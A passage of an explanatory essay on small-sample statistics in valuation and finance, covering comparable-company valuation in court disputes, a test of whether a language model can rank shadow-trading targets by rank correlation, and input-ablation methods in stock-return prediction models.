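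Cooper and Lambertides also derive a rule for adding a single peer. Each new peer has an ideal weight in the average, which depends on how much its multiple adds to the information in the others. Including the peer reduces the error only if its actual weight is less than twice the ideal weight. In a simple average of eleven firms, each firm has a weight of 9%, so the eleventh makes the estimate worse if its ideal weight is below 4.5%. A valuer can't observe the ideal weight and so can never be certain that one more peer will help.

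Averaging helps even less when the peers' deviations are correlated. Suppose that all the peers have heavy debts and the target has none, so that a rise in interest rates lowers all the peers' multiples together. If every pair of peers has a correlation of r, the variance of their average is

σ²(r + (1 − r)/k)

With r at 0.3, the average of ten peers has a variance of 0.37σ² instead of 0.10σ², which is no better than the average of three independent peers. Even the average of an unlimited number of such peers would be little more accurate than that of three independent ones. If the target's own deviation is unrelated to theirs, going from 10 peers to 100 cuts the total error by about 2%.

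### Experts who choose their own peers

Two valuers can follow equally good methods and still disagree widely about a firm's value. If each uses five independent peers and they share none, the difference between their estimates has a standard deviation of σ√(1/5 + 1/5), or 0.63σ. With σ at 0.30, this is about 19% of the firm's value. The gap is likely to be larger in a lawsuit, because each side hires its own expert and one side benefits from a high figure while the other benefits from a low one.

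American courts often have to value companies, for example when shareholders reject a merger price and ask a judge to determine the fair value of their shares. In a case over the buyout of the computer maker Dell, the two sides' experts gave valuations about $28 billion apart. In *Validating Valuation*, Baker, Gelbach and Talley (2026) examined how far apart experts' valuations could get using only choices that textbooks allow.

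They took data on US listed companies from 2000 to 2020, excluded financial firms, and drew 10,000 random combinations of firm and date. Each target had at least nine possible peers with the same two-digit industry code. A computer then valued each target in 24 versions of the standard method. The versions differed in four respects:

- which of two textbooks supplied the list of characteristics for judging similarity
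- whether the valuation used five, seven or nine peers
- which of two formulas measured the distance between firms
- whether the peers' multiples were combined by mean or median

Every version multiplied the target's operating profit for the latest quarter by the peers' ratio of market value to operating profit.

One of the targets, the trucking company Landstar System in March 2018, had 12 possible peers. The 24 versions gave values from $3.8 billion to $9.7 billion, and the stock market valued it at about $4.5 billion.

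Baker and colleagues then imagined a defence expert who submits the second-lowest of the 24 values and a plaintiff's expert who submits the second-highest. Across the 10,000 targets, the low values clustered around 25% below the market value and the high ones around 25% above it. The two experts therefore typically differed by about half the firm's market value, even though both used textbook methods.

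A judge could avoid the partisanship by taking the median of all 24 valuations. These medians were centred on the market value, but even excluding estimates that missed by more than 75%, nearly a quarter of the medians were off by more than 40% (10% were too low and 13% too high).

Some of this error comes from the version of the method that Baker and colleagues chose. They used past profit for a single quarter and combined the multiples by the ordinary mean or median, whereas Liu and colleagues had found forecast earnings and the harmonic mean more accurate. The simulation also picks peers by a distance formula, so it does not test whether an honest expert who knows the businesses would pick better ones. It is still good evidence of how far a partisan expert could move a valuation. Baker and colleagues answer a different objection, that the simulation exaggerates experts' freedom, by arguing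 that real experts probably have more discretion than the 24 versions allow.

### Regression instead of expert choice

Baker and colleagues propose to let past market data determine the weight of each peer. Their first version takes the target's multiple over the previous eight quarters and looks for the combination of peers' multiples that best reproduces it. With 12 peers and only eight quarters, an ordinary regression could fit the past perfectly by chance and then predict badly. Penalised regression reduces this risk by discouraging large weights. One form, called the lasso, chooses the weights that minimise

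Σ(actual − predicted)² + λΣ|weight|

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. The lasso gives many peers a weight of exactly zero, so it selects peers as well as weighting them. Ridge regression penalises the squares of the weights and usually keeps every peer, and the elastic net combines the two penalties. To choose λ, Baker and colleagues left out one quarter at a time, predicted it from the others, and kept the λ that gave the smallest errors.

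For Landstar, all three forms came within 4.5% of the actual multiple. Over the 10,000 targets, their errors were centred near zero and varied less than those of the median of the 24 standard versions. Predicting market value directly instead of the multiple reduced the errors, and using daily data reduced them further.

The most accurate models used daily returns. They measured how the target's shares had moved with the stock market and with its peers over 250 trading days. They then took the target's market value at the end of the last quarter and applied the predicted returns for each day up to the valuation date.

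The penalty contributed little to this result. Baker and colleagues also ran an ordinary regression on daily returns that gave all the peers equal weight, and it did about as well as the penalised versions. That comparison works as an ablation because it removes both the penalty and the selection of peers. Baker and colleagues attribute the largest improvement to the daily returns.

The returns models also started from the target's market value at most 50 trading days earlier, which the standard method did not use. Most share prices change fairly little in ten weeks, so this value might have been a good estimate even without any adjustment. Baker and colleagues do not report how accurate it would have been, so it is hard to tell how much the peers contributed. The method also cannot value a private company or one about to list its shares, because neither has a history of market prices.

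### The DFC Global case

Baker and colleagues also applied their models to a real dispute. In 2014 the private equity firm Lone Star bought DFC Global, a payday lender, for $9.50 a share, and some shareholders went to court for a higher price. Their expert valued the shares at $17.90 by discounting cash flows. He also used ten comparable companies to estimate a range of $11.38 to $26.95, but gave that range no weight in his final opinion. The company's expert arrived at $7.94, the average of a cash flow valuation and an estimate of $8.07 from comparable companies.

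The judge accepted the $8.07 estimate, partly because the shareholders' expert could not justify basing his own on the 75th percentile of the peers' multiples. The judge then averaged the $8.07 with the deal price and his own cash flow valuation of $13.07 to reach $10.21. The Delaware Supreme Court later sent the case back to him, and the parties settled.

The regression estimates also varied widely. Regressions on quarterly market values gave $13.59 to $15.08 a share, those on daily market values gave $6.98 to $9.74, and those on daily returns gave about $8.04 to $9.19. The highest estimate was more than twice the lowest, a ratio almost as large as that between the two experts' final figures. Baker and colleagues prefer daily returns, which had the smallest errors in the simulation. They settle on a value of roughly $10, although all the returns estimates they list are lower.

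An expert could choose among regressions much as experts now choose among peers. Baker and colleagues suggest that judges require each expert to report the method's errors on data that played no part in fitting it, and give the most weight to the most accurate method. This would be an improvement, because judges now usually have to compare the experts' reasoning without knowing how often either method is right. In the DFC case, such a rule would probably have excluded the quarterly regressions and their high values.

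However, a model with a good average record may still be inaccurate in a particular dispute. The DFC models used prices up to the end of 2013 to estimate a value for 13 June 2014, more than twice as far ahead as in any of the simulated cases. DFC had also reported disappointing earnings during the sale process, which other companies' returns would not reflect. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that their approach assumes a stable relationship between the target and its peers, which may not hold in a bankruptcy, for example.

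In *Valuation Follies*, an earlier draft of the study, Baker, Gelbach and Talley concede that machine learning works best with large amounts of comparable data, which are not always available in valuation disputes. They respond that the standard method has the same weakness. They have a point, but an expert with three good peers can at least examine those firms' contracts and customers, while a regression uses only their prices.

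Courts have less drastic ways to restrain experts. Some judges now make expert reports public after the trial, hoping that fear of embarrassment will discourage extreme valuations. Legal scholars have also proposed that the court hire its own expert, or that the judge be required to choose one side's figure rather than a number in between, so that an extreme figure is more likely to lose. These measures would still let experts choose the peers, and would mainly reduce their incentive to choose them for their effect on the result. They would not reduce the large errors that remained in the simulation even when peers were chosen neutrally.

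The simulation measures accuracy against market prices, but Delaware law requires the judge to determine the fair value of the company as a going concern. The two may differ, and shareholders who go to court sometimes argue that the market had undervalued their company. A regression fitted to the company's past market prices would reproduce any undervaluation. An expert who chose peers for their business characteristics could in principle correct it, but a partisan expert could also choose peers to support a claim of undervaluation that never existed.

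## Rank correlation with seven or eight firms: thirty takeovers

Courts also have to decide whether firms are comparable in a new kind of insider trading case. In shadow trading, a person uses confidential information about one company to trade shares of another whose price is likely to react to the same news. Wilson, MacKay and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Identify Shadow Trading Targets?*, tested whether a language model could predict which companies these would be. They computed a separate rank correlation for each of thirty takeovers, with only five to ten firms in each, and chance often produces strong correlations in lists that short.

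### The legal question

On 18 August 2016 Matthew Panuwat, an executive at the cancer drug company Medivation, learned that Pfizer was likely to buy it. Within minutes he bought options that would pay off if the shares of another cancer drug company, Incyte, went up. Pfizer's deal became public four days later, Incyte's shares rose by about 8%, and Panuwat made just over $100,000. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued him, and its *Matthew Panuwat* (2024) reports that a jury found him liable. According to Akin Gump's *Both Sides Receive Skepticism from Ninth Circuit in SEC v. Panuwat* (2026), the judges who heard his appeal in June 2026 asked both sides hard questions. They had still not ruled in August.

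*Shadow trading* (Golemac, Nguyen and Li, 2025) describes the economic evidence at the trial. The SEC's expert testified that Incyte's rise was too large to be normal fluctuation. She added that the shares had risen by more than 5%, after allowing for the market, on two earlier takeover rumours in the industry. The defence's experts objected that this was a small and selective sample. Their objection was reasonable, because three rises mean much less if Incyte failed to react to a dozen other takeovers that nobody mentioned.

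Wilson and colleagues also object that the SEC already knew Incyte's shares had jumped when it argued that the two companies were linked, while an insider has to know beforehand which shares are off limits. For example, the SEC described both companies as mid-cap, but Incyte was worth $14.3 billion the day before the announcement, above the usual mid-cap range of $2 billion to $10 billion. If annual reports reveal which firms are linked, an insider could in principle identify them in advance.

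### How the test worked

Ten of the thirty takeovers were in biopharmaceuticals, and five each were in consumer staples, technology, the car industry and finance. For each takeover, Wilson and colleagues gave Google's language model Gemini 3.1 Pro management's discussion of the business from the target's annual report and asked for the ten most similar listed companies. The model then read the same section of those companies' reports and gave each company a similarity score from 0 to 1.

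The realised outcome was each peer's abnormal return on announcement day, meaning its share return minus that of a fund that tracks its industry. On the day of the Medivation announcement, Incyte's shares rose 7.7% and the biotech fund rose 2.7%, so Incyte's abnormal return was 5.0%.

Many peers dropped out because their reports had too little text, or because their shares had since left the exchange and the price records were missing. This left 217 pairs of score and return, about seven per takeover, and only five for Medivation. Losing the delisted peers may have caused survivorship bias, because companies often leave the exchange when someone buys them, and likely takeover targets are the peers one would expect to gain most from news of a takeover.

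Scores and returns agreed best when AbbVie bought the cancer drug company ImmunoGen in 2023. The study lists returns for nine of ImmunoGen's peers but scores for only eight of them, so n is 8.

| Peer | Similarity score | Rank by score | Abnormal return | Rank by return | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADC Therapeutics | 0.93 | 1 | +5.5% | 3 | 4 |
| Sutro | 0.87 | 2 | +10.7% | 1 | 1 |
| MacroGenics | 0.74 | 3 | +6.9% | 2 | 1 |
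| CytomX | 0.68 | 4 | +2.2% | 5 | 1 |
| Bicycle | 0.61 | 5 | +4.2% | 4 | 1 |
| Zymeworks | 0.52 | 6 | −1.7% | 8 | 4 |
| Genmab | 0.40 | 7 | −1.2% | 7 | 0 |
| Kura Oncology | 0.35 | 8 | −0.4% | 6 | 4 |

The squared differences add up to 16, so ρ = 1 − 96/504 = 0.81.

### Counting the orderings

A permutation test measures how often chance alone would give a correlation this strong. If the scores had nothing to do with the returns, each of the eight returns could equally well have belonged to any of the firms. Eight returns can be arranged in 8 × 7 × 6 × … × 1 = 40,320 orders, and a computer can calculate ρ for each. About 900 of them, or 2.2%, have a ρ of at least 0.81 or at most −0.81, so the p-value is 0.022. The test is two-sided because it counts strong correlations in both directions. By convention, a result is statistically significant if p is below 0.05. For takeovers with nine or ten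 peers, Wilson and colleagues used 200,000 random reorderings instead of every possible order.

A very short list can't produce a significant result. Without ties, the smallest possible two-sided p is 2/n!, where n! is the number of ways to order n firms, because the observed order and its reverse always count towards p. *The failure of the law of brevity in two New World primates* (2012) derives this limit for studies of monkeys that have only a few calls. Four firms can be ordered in 24 ways, so even a perfect ranking has a p of 2/24, or 0.083. With five firms, a perfect ranking has a p of 0.017, but swapping two neighbours lowers ρ to 0.9 and raises p to 0.083.

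For longer lists there is a shortcut, which is to calculate

t = ρ√((n − 2) / (1 − ρ²))

and look up the result in a standard table of Student's t distribution. *Relations between the core populations and the parent clump physical properties* (2025), a study of star formation, uses it for 840 clumps of gas and finds that a ρ of only 0.07 is significant. The textbook *Foundations of Descriptive and Inferential Statistics* (2013) reserves its version of the test for samples of 30 or more. With few firms the shortcut is too lenient:

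| Number of firms | ρ needed for p < 0.05, exact | ρ needed according to the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | impossible | 0.95 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 8 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| 20 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| 30 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

For ImmunoGen, the shortcut gives a p of 0.015 instead of 0.022. With six firms, the exact p is 0.033 for a ρ of 0.89 and 0.058 for a ρ of 0.83, so one firm finishing one place lower can decide whether a result counts as significant.

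*A Robust Spearman Correlation Coefficient Permutation Test* (2020) explains that the permutation test is exact for testing whether two quantities are independent, but can be invalid for testing whether their rank correlation is zero. Suppose the most similar peers always react most strongly to a takeover, but are as likely to fall as to rise. Similarity scores and returns are then dependent even though the true ρ is zero, and the test will give significant results more than 5% of the time.

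### One significant result in thirty

ImmunoGen was the only one of the thirty takeovers with a significant correlation. Wilson and colleagues note that even if the scores were useless, thirty tests at a 5% threshold would produce 1.5 significant results on average. The true figure is about 1.2, because ρ can take only certain values for a short list, which makes the exact tests stricter than 5%. The chance of at least one significant result is still about 70%. Trying many models and reporting the best can produce a significant result by chance in the same way.

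One remedy is to divide the threshold by the number of tests, which would require a p-value below 0.0017. ImmunoGen's p-value is far above that. Nine of the takeovers had only five or six peers, too few to reach it even with a perfect ranking.

Even if ImmunoGen had been the only takeover tested, its ρ would be a very imprecise estimate. The usual way to find an approximate 95% interval is to convert ρ to a scale on which its error is roughly normal:

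z = ½ ln((1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ))

For a ρ of 0.81, z is 1.13. Its standard error is about √(1.06 / (n − 3)), or 0.46 with eight firms, so the interval for z runs from 0.22 to 2.03. Converting back gives an interval for ρ of 0.22 to 0.97, which ranges from a weak relationship to a nearly perfect one. This method is rough with so few firms, and another common formula for the standard error puts the lower end at about 0.11. Removing either CytomX or Bicycle lowers ρ to 0.75, below the 0.79 needed for significance with seven firms.

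A test's power is the chance that it detects a relationship that really exists. For a useful but modest true ρ of 0.3, z is 0.31, and the number of firms needed for 80% power is

n = 3 + 1.06 × ((1.96 + 0.84) / 0.31)² ≈ 90

The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Detecting a true ρ of 0.5 would take about 31 firms. With eight firms, a test would detect a true ρ of 0.3 only about one time in ten, so each of the 29 non-significant results is very weak evidence against a correlation of that size. An estimated ρ from eight firms must be at least 0.74 to be significant, so if the true value is 0.3, any significant positive estimate is more than twice the true value.

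### Outliers and ties

Wilson and colleagues also fitted a straight line to the returns in each takeover. They labelled 14 cases as supporting the theory, 12 as contradicting it and 4 as mixed, and chose these labels after seeing the returns. In several cases the line and the rank correlation disagreed because of one firm.

| Takeover target | Outlying peer | Place by similarity | Abnormal return | ρ with all peers | ρ without the outlier |
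|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karuna | Reviva | 1st of 8 | +17.0% | −0.24 | −0.86 |
| Medivation | Puma | tied last of 5 | +6.4% | −0.10 | +0.40 |
| Mead Johnson | Herbalife | last of 9 | +1.1% | 0.00 | +0.43 |

In the Karuna takeover, Reviva beat the biotech fund by 17 percentage points, and no other peer beat it by more than 3. Reviva's gain was enough to make the fitted line slope in the direction the theory predicts. In the rank correlation, however, it counts only as first place, and the other seven firms came out in nearly the reverse of the predicted order. Without Reviva, they would be significant evidence against the theory (p = 0.024). That doesn't justify removing Reviva, since it was the most similar firm and gained the most, as the theory predicts. An equal investment in each of the eight firms would have beaten the fund by about 3 percentage points, with roughly 70% of that lead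 coming from Reviva.

Ranks limit the influence of an extreme return. For Mead Johnson, Herbalife's gain made the fitted line slope against the theory, while ρ was exactly zero. But ranks don't limit the influence of a firm that finishes far from its predicted place. Puma's return was only slightly higher than Incyte's, and it lowered ρ so much because the model had ranked Puma last of five firms.

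In the Medivation case, Puma and another peer, Celldex, tied at 0.55. The correlation ρ would be +0.1 with Puma ranked ahead and −0.3 with Celldex ahead. Averaging their ranks, the usual treatment for ties, gives −0.10, though applying the short d² formula to those ranks would wrongly give −0.08. A permutation test needs no correction for the tie because every reshuffle contains it. Ties are fairly common in scores from language models, which tend to give round numbers.

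### Firms that move together

When BB&T agreed to buy SunTrust in 2019, all seven peer banks beat the financial-sector fund, by between 1.2 and 5.3 percentage points. Wilson and colleagues suggest that investors took the deal as a sign that regulators would allow more large bank mergers, and that this outweighed any effect of similarity. But raising every bank's return by the same amount would not have changed the ranking, so news lowers ρ only if it affects some firms more than others in a way the scores fail to predict.

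News that affects only part of a list is a bigger problem for the permutation test, which assumes that any return could have belonged to any firm. Suppose four of eight peers make one type of drug and the other four make another. The model scores every firm in the first group above every firm in the second, and the announcement lifts all of one group's returns above the other's for reasons unrelated to similarity. Either group is equally likely to have the higher returns, and the order within each group is random. The test then has, in effect, only two observations, yet ρ will be above 0.74 or below −0.74 in 63% of cases. A valid test would give such a result in fewer than 5%.

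This could have happened with ImmunoGen, where the five peers with the highest scores beat the biotech fund and the other three trailed it. If the five rose for one shared reason, such as enthusiasm for ImmunoGen's kind of cancer drug, a p of 0.022 overstates the evidence. Golemac and colleagues similarly argue that in shadow trading cases, an expert has to rule out industry-wide news before concluding that one company's announcement moved another's shares.

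### Pooling short lists

Combining many short lists can provide the statistical power that each one lacks, but ranking all the firms together can create a misleading correlation. Suppose two takeovers have eight peers each, with no relationship between score and return within either group. If every peer in one group has a higher score and a higher return than every peer in the other, ranking all sixteen firms together gives an average ρ of about 0.75, entirely because of the difference between the two groups.

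Wilson and colleagues avoided this by ranking the firms within each takeover and reshuffling returns only among peers of the same target. The pooled ρ over all 217 observations was 0.066 (p = 0.37). The thirty separate correlations averaged 0.046 (95% interval −0.08 to 0.18). Pooling this way loses a little information, so the 217 observations carry about as much as a single list of 188 firms. That is still plenty to detect a true ρ of 0.3, and a pooled ρ of about 0.14 would have been significant.

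Pooling also requires the takeovers to be reasonably independent. These mostly were, since they happened on different days, although a few peers such as Exelixis appear in several. The predicted effect should also have the same direction every time. When Amazon bought the grocer Whole Foods, eight of nine peers did worse than the sector fund, presumably because investors feared the new competitor. ρ was +0.42, so the more similar grocers tended to do better, but Wilson and colleagues counted the result as support for the theory, reasoning that the most similar grocers fell furthest. If similarity raised returns in some takeovers and lowered them in others, the average ρ could be near zero even if the scores were informative.

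The spread of the thirty correlations gives a rough check on this. If the scores worked in some takeovers and backfired in others, the correlations would vary more than chance alone would explain. Their standard deviation was 0.35, below the 0.41 or so that useless scores would produce with lists of these lengths. The spread therefore shows no sign that the method works for some kinds of takeover, and ImmunoGen's 0.81 looks like chance, as does the −0.80 for the chipmaker Broadcom. The average of −0.24 for the five technology takeovers is also within the range expected by chance.

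The interval up to 0.18 is fairly good evidence that these scores do not rank peers usefully. It is weaker evidence about whether insiders can tell which firms are linked. Wilson and colleagues scored each takeover only once, and did not compare the model with simpler methods, such as industry codes, or with randomly chosen firms from the same sector. The test included only firms that the model had already picked as close peers, so the correlations measure whether the closest of these moved more than the rest, not whether the whole group moved more than unrelated companies. For SunTrust, ρ was −0.25, but an insider who had bought any of the seven banks before the announcement would have earned more than the sector fund that day.

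## Removing inputs one at a time: a model of US stock returns

The takeover study had 217 pairs of score and return. Far more data is available on ordinary share returns, and with enough of it researchers can also test which inputs a forecasting model depends on. In *Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning*, Gu, Kelly and Xiu (2020) compared 13 models that forecast the next month's return on US shares. They then neutralised one input at a time and measured how much worse each model fitted. Their ranking of inputs is widely cited, but removing inputs in a different way can change the ranking, especially when many of the inputs are similar.

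### The data and the test

The data cover almost 30,000 shares from March 1957 to December 2016, with more than 6,200 in an average month. For each share, Gu, Kelly and Xiu had 94 characteristics, such as the company's size, its profitability and the share's return over the past year. They also had eight measures of market and economic conditions, such as the Treasury bill rate. They used each characteristic both on its own and multiplied by each of the eight measures, so that the effect of a company's debt, for example, could vary with interest rates. With 74 industry indicators, this made 94 × 9 + 74 = 920 inputs.

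To avoid look-ahead bias, they waited at least six months before using annual accounts and at least four months before using quarterly accounts. Each month they ranked all shares on each characteristic and replaced the raw values with these ranks, scaled to run from −1 to 1.

They trained the models on data from 1957 to 1974, used a validation period from 1975 to 1986 to choose settings such as the strength of a penalty, and reserved 1987 to 2016 for testing. Each year they refitted the models with one more year of training data and moved the validation period forward by a year, so the test has 30 rolling origins.

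The score was the out-of-sample R², computed over all shares and months in the test period:

R² = 1 − Σ(return − forecast)² / Σ return²

Returns here are measured in excess of the Treasury bill rate. A model that always forecast zero would have an R² of zero, and a worse model would have a negative R². Many studies use the historical average return as the benchmark instead of zero. That average is a very poor forecast for single shares, and Gu, Kelly and Xiu calculate that using it as the benchmark would have raised every model's R² by about three percentage points.

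| Model | Out-of-sample R², monthly |
|---|---|
| Linear regression, all 920 inputs | −3.46% |
| Linear regression, 3 inputs | 0.16% |
| Elastic net | 0.11% |
| Random forest | 0.33% |
| Boosted trees | 0.34% |
| Neural network with three hidden layers | 0.40% |

The two tree methods combine many decision trees. Each tree sorts shares into groups by a series of yes-or-no questions and forecasts the average return of each group. A random forest averages trees grown on different samples of the data, while boosting adds trees one at a time, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones.

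The best R² corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.06 between forecast and return, but that can still be valuable across thousands of shares. A portfolio that bought the tenth of shares with the highest neural network forecasts and sold short the tenth with the lowest had an annual return 1.35 times its volatility, before trading costs. That ratio was more than double that of a leading regression-based strategy.

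The first two rows of the table amount to a large ablation. Cutting the linear regression to three inputs (size, the ratio of book value to market value, and momentum, which is the share's past return) and refitting it raised its R² by more than three and a half percentage points. Removing inputs helped because the full regression had fitted noise in the training data.

### Which inputs mattered

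Gu, Kelly and Xiu ranked the characteristics by setting one at a time to zero for every share and month, leaving the rest of the fitted model unchanged, and recording the fall in R². Because they had converted characteristics to ranks, zero represented the middle share in each month. They had also replaced missing values with the month's median, so setting a characteristic to zero was equivalent to treating it as missing for every share.

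The most important inputs were largely the same across the models and fell into four groups. Recent price trends ranked first, including the past month's return, which tends to reverse, and momentum over the past year, which tends to continue. Next came measures of liquidity (how easily investors can trade a share), such as trading volume and the company's market value. Measures of risk, such as volatility and beta, ranked third, followed by valuation ratios and accounting signals, such as earnings relative to price and asset growth. The penalised linear models relied very heavily on price trends, while the trees and neural networks drew on a wider range of characteristics. Of the eight market-wide measures, the whole market's book-to-market ratio was important in every model, while market volatility made little difference in any of them.

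Gu, Kelly and Xiu measured these falls in R² on the training data and averaged them over the yearly fits. The ranking therefore shows which inputs the models used, not necessarily which ones improved their forecasts. An input that led a model to fit noise would also look important, and removing it could improve forecasts for later years.

Later studies support parts of the ranking. *Significance of predictors* re-examined 166 characteristics from earlier research and also found that momentum and trading measures had the most predictive power. *Rethinking Variable Importance in Machine Learning* (Jo and Kim, 2026) measured what characteristics added to portfolios out of sample. Liquidity and risk signals mattered most, and some predictors reduced returns. The study also found that microcaps, the smallest listed companies, distort the results. Gu, Kelly and Xiu had included stocks priced below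 $5 and weighted every stock equally in R², so very small companies had a large influence on their ranking.

The test also has a hindsight problem, because researchers discovered many of the 94 characteristics after the test period had begun. Narasimhan Jegadeesh and Sheridan Titman published their study of momentum in 1993, but the models used momentum to forecast returns in 1987. Li, Yan and colleagues (2022) removed this hindsight by letting their models choose from a very large set of signals built mechanically from company accounts. The resulting strategies still made money out of sample, but significantly less than earlier studies had reported. Signals built from past returns gave much the same result. An ablation can't detect this bias, because the characteristics were already on the list when the tester started removing them.

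### Four ways to remove an input

Gu, Kelly and Xiu neutralised inputs in a fitted model. They replaced every value of one input with a constant, such as its mean or median, and scored the model again without refitting it. The fall in the score measures how much this particular model uses variation in that input.

Shuffling also leaves the fitted model unchanged. The tester randomly reassigns the input's actual values among the cases and scores the model again, usually repeating this several times and averaging the scores. Each case then has a plausible value that belongs to another case, so the test measures how much worse the model performs when the input is misleading.

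The tester can also delete the input, fit the model again from scratch and score the new model on the same test cases. The difference in scores measures what the input adds that the remaining inputs cannot supply, which is what someone deciding whether to pay for a data source wants to know. This takes a lot of computing, since refitting one of the return models without each of the 94 characteristics in turn, for all 30 years, would take 2,820 fits. The tester should also choose the new model's settings by the same process used for the old one. Otherwise the new model may score worse because its settings were chosen for a different set of inputs.

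A Shapley value is the average amount an input adds to the model's score across every order in which the inputs could be added. Lloyd Shapley proposed the method in 1953 as a way to divide a group's winnings according to what each player contributed. Here the inputs are the players and the score is the winnings. The values add up exactly to the full model's score, so they divide the credit for it among the inputs. With 94 inputs there are about 2 × 10²⁸ subsets to score, so in practice software uses a sample of them or a mathematical shortcut. As before, the tester must choose whether to leave out an input by neutralising it, shuffling it or refitting the model without it.

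The common software version, SHAP, divides each prediction among the inputs, instead of dividing the score. It measures how far each input moves the forecasts, so an input can have a high SHAP value even if it makes them less accurate. *Significance of predictors* used SHAP for its ranking.

### Two inputs with a correlation of 0.9

The methods can disagree widely even in a very simple model. Suppose an outcome y depends on two inputs:

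y = x₁ + x₂ + noise

The inputs could be two measures of a company's profit. The inputs and the noise each have a mean of zero and a variance of 1. The two inputs have a correlation of 0.9 with each other, and the noise is independent of both. The variance of y is 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.9 + 1 = 4.8. With plenty of data, a regression finds the correct formula and leaves only the noise unexplained, so R² is 1 − 1/4.8, or 0.79.

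| What the tester does | Prediction | Variance of the error | R² | Loss of R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | x₁ + x₂ | 1.00 | 0.79 | – |
| Drops x₂ and refits | 1.9x₁ | 1.19 | 0.75 | 0.04 |
| Sets x₂ to its mean | x₁ | 2.00 | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| Shuffles x₂ | x₁ + another case's x₂ | 3.00 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Removes both inputs | 0 | 4.80 | 0.00 | 0.79 |

Removing the same input therefore lowers R² by 0.04, 0.21 or 0.42, and all three figures are correct. The correlation between x₁ and x₂ is 0.9, so x₁ accounts for 0.9², or 81%, of the variance of x₂. The refitted model loses only the other 19%, which lowers R² by 0.19/4.8, or 0.04.

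When the tester sets x₂ to its mean, the weight on x₁ stays at 1, although 1.9 would now be better. The model loses the whole variance of x₂, a loss of 1/4.8. Shuffling x₂ doubles the loss because it removes the correct value and adds a wrong one with the same variance. If the inputs had been uncorrelated, refitting without x₂ and setting x₂ to its mean would have produced the same loss.

Shuffling also creates cases that hardly ever occur. It raises the standard deviation of the difference between x₁ and x₂ from 0.45 to 1.41. If the inputs are normally distributed, a difference of 1.41 or more occurs in about one original case in 600 and about one shuffled case in three. A linear model extends its straight line to such cases, but a tree or a neural network has had few like them in its training data and may give almost any answer. Part of the loss may then come from how the model behaves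 on unrealistic companies, such as one with record earnings and no cash coming in.

The Shapley value of x₂ is 0.40, the average of the 0.75 it adds to R² if it enters first and the 0.04 it adds if it enters after x₁. The two inputs share the total R² of 0.79 equally, which seems fair, but adding a redundant column changes the division. With an exact copy of x₂ in the data, the two copies together receive 0.51 and x₁ receives 0.28, although the copy adds no information. So a type of information can gain credit just because the data contain several versions of it.

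### Removing groups of inputs

In the example, dropping either input and refitting the model produces a loss of 0.04, while dropping both produces a loss of 0.79. A tester who drops them only one at a time might conclude that neither matters, because the remaining input supplies what the two share. Removing them together shows how much the model depends on that shared information. To shuffle a group of inputs, the tester should move each case's values together, so that every case receives the complete set from one other case. This keeps combinations within the group realistic, but not combinations of the group with the other inputs.

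In *Relevance-Based Importance*, Czasonis, Kritzman and Turkington (2024) raise the same difficulty about the t-statistic, the usual measure of an input's importance in a linear regression. They say it is hard to interpret when inputs are collinear, meaning that some can be predicted closely from others, and impossible to interpret if the relationship between inputs and outcome changes with conditions. Such changes are likely over sixty years of share returns.

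Many of the return models' inputs overlapped. Past returns over six and twelve months, for example, cover some of the same months. Gu, Kelly and Xiu zeroed the characteristics one at a time and then sorted them into four groups, so the ranking does not show how much accuracy the models would lose without any information on price trends. A fairer comparison would zero each group as a whole and also refit the models without it. The tester should define the groups by meaning or correlation before seeing the results, because otherwise they could easily draw the boundaries so that a favoured group comes first.

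### Overlapping factors in FactorBench

Overlap is a larger problem when computers generate the inputs. *FactorBench* (Wang and Ventre, 2026) compared nine automated methods for finding factors, which are formulas or programs that give each share a score meant to predict its return. The methods ranged from genetic programming, which evolves formulas by mutation and selection, to agents built on language models. They produced 4,914 factors for large companies in the United States, Hong Kong, mainland China, Britain and Japan. Many were near-duplicates. In Japan, two factors from the same run of the AlphaQCM method typically had a rank correlation of about 0.67.

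Before combining a method's factors into a single score, Wang and Ventre ranked them by their predictive power in the validation period, 2022 to 2023. They then went down the list and kept a factor only if its rank correlation with every factor already kept was below 0.8, ignoring sign. This removes close copies, but which factors remain depends on the order. For example, if factor B has a correlation of 0.85 with both A and C, and A and C have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, the rule keeps only B when B ranks first, but keeps both A and C when A ranks first. A small difference in validation scores can change the order, so a factor's absence from the final list is poor evidence that it was useless. The rule also misses overlap among three or more factors. The sum of two independent factors of equal variance has a correlation of about 0.7 with each, so it passes although it adds nothing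 to them.

Wang and Ventre also removed five familiar traits together: beta, volatility, momentum, short-term reversal and liquidity. These overlap heavily with the three groups at the top of Gu, Kelly and Xiu's ranking. On each date, they regressed the scores on all five traits and kept only the part of each score that the traits did not explain. They then correlated these remainders with returns over the next 20 trading days. Removing all five in one regression avoids the problem in the two-input example, because none of the five can stand in for another.

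| Source of the factors | Correlation with returns | After removing the five traits | Annual long-short return | After removing the five traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R&D-Agent (language model) | 0.0253 | 0.0011 | 6.5% | −1.6% |
| AlphaQCM (reinforcement learning) | 0.0191 | 0.0175 | 3.7% | 1.3% |
| Genetic programming | 0.0165 | −0.0067 | 3.7% | −2.0% |
| Alpha101 (published formulas) | 0.0238 | 0.0237 | 2.6% | 3.0% |

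The results are for combined scores in the test period, January 2024 to October 2025, and returns are after trading costs. R&D-Agent had the highest correlation of any method, but nearly all of it came from the five traits. Wang and Ventre suggest that its language model may tend to produce ideas already familiar from financial writing. AlphaQCM was the only automated method that still made money after the adjustment, though Alpha101, a set of formulas published in 2016, did better.

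AlphaQCM's lead is uncertain. Its long-short results were strong in the United States and Japan but close to zero or negative in the other three markets, and Wang and Ventre conclude that no type of method consistently performs best. They used fixed lists of companies throughout, which they acknowledge may cause survivorship bias. The American list, for example, includes Palantir, which first listed its shares in 2020, three years after the training period began. The adjustment covers only the linear effects of five traits, so the remaining correlation may still reflect another well-known pattern, such as differences between industries.

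### Inputs to a model of valuation multiples

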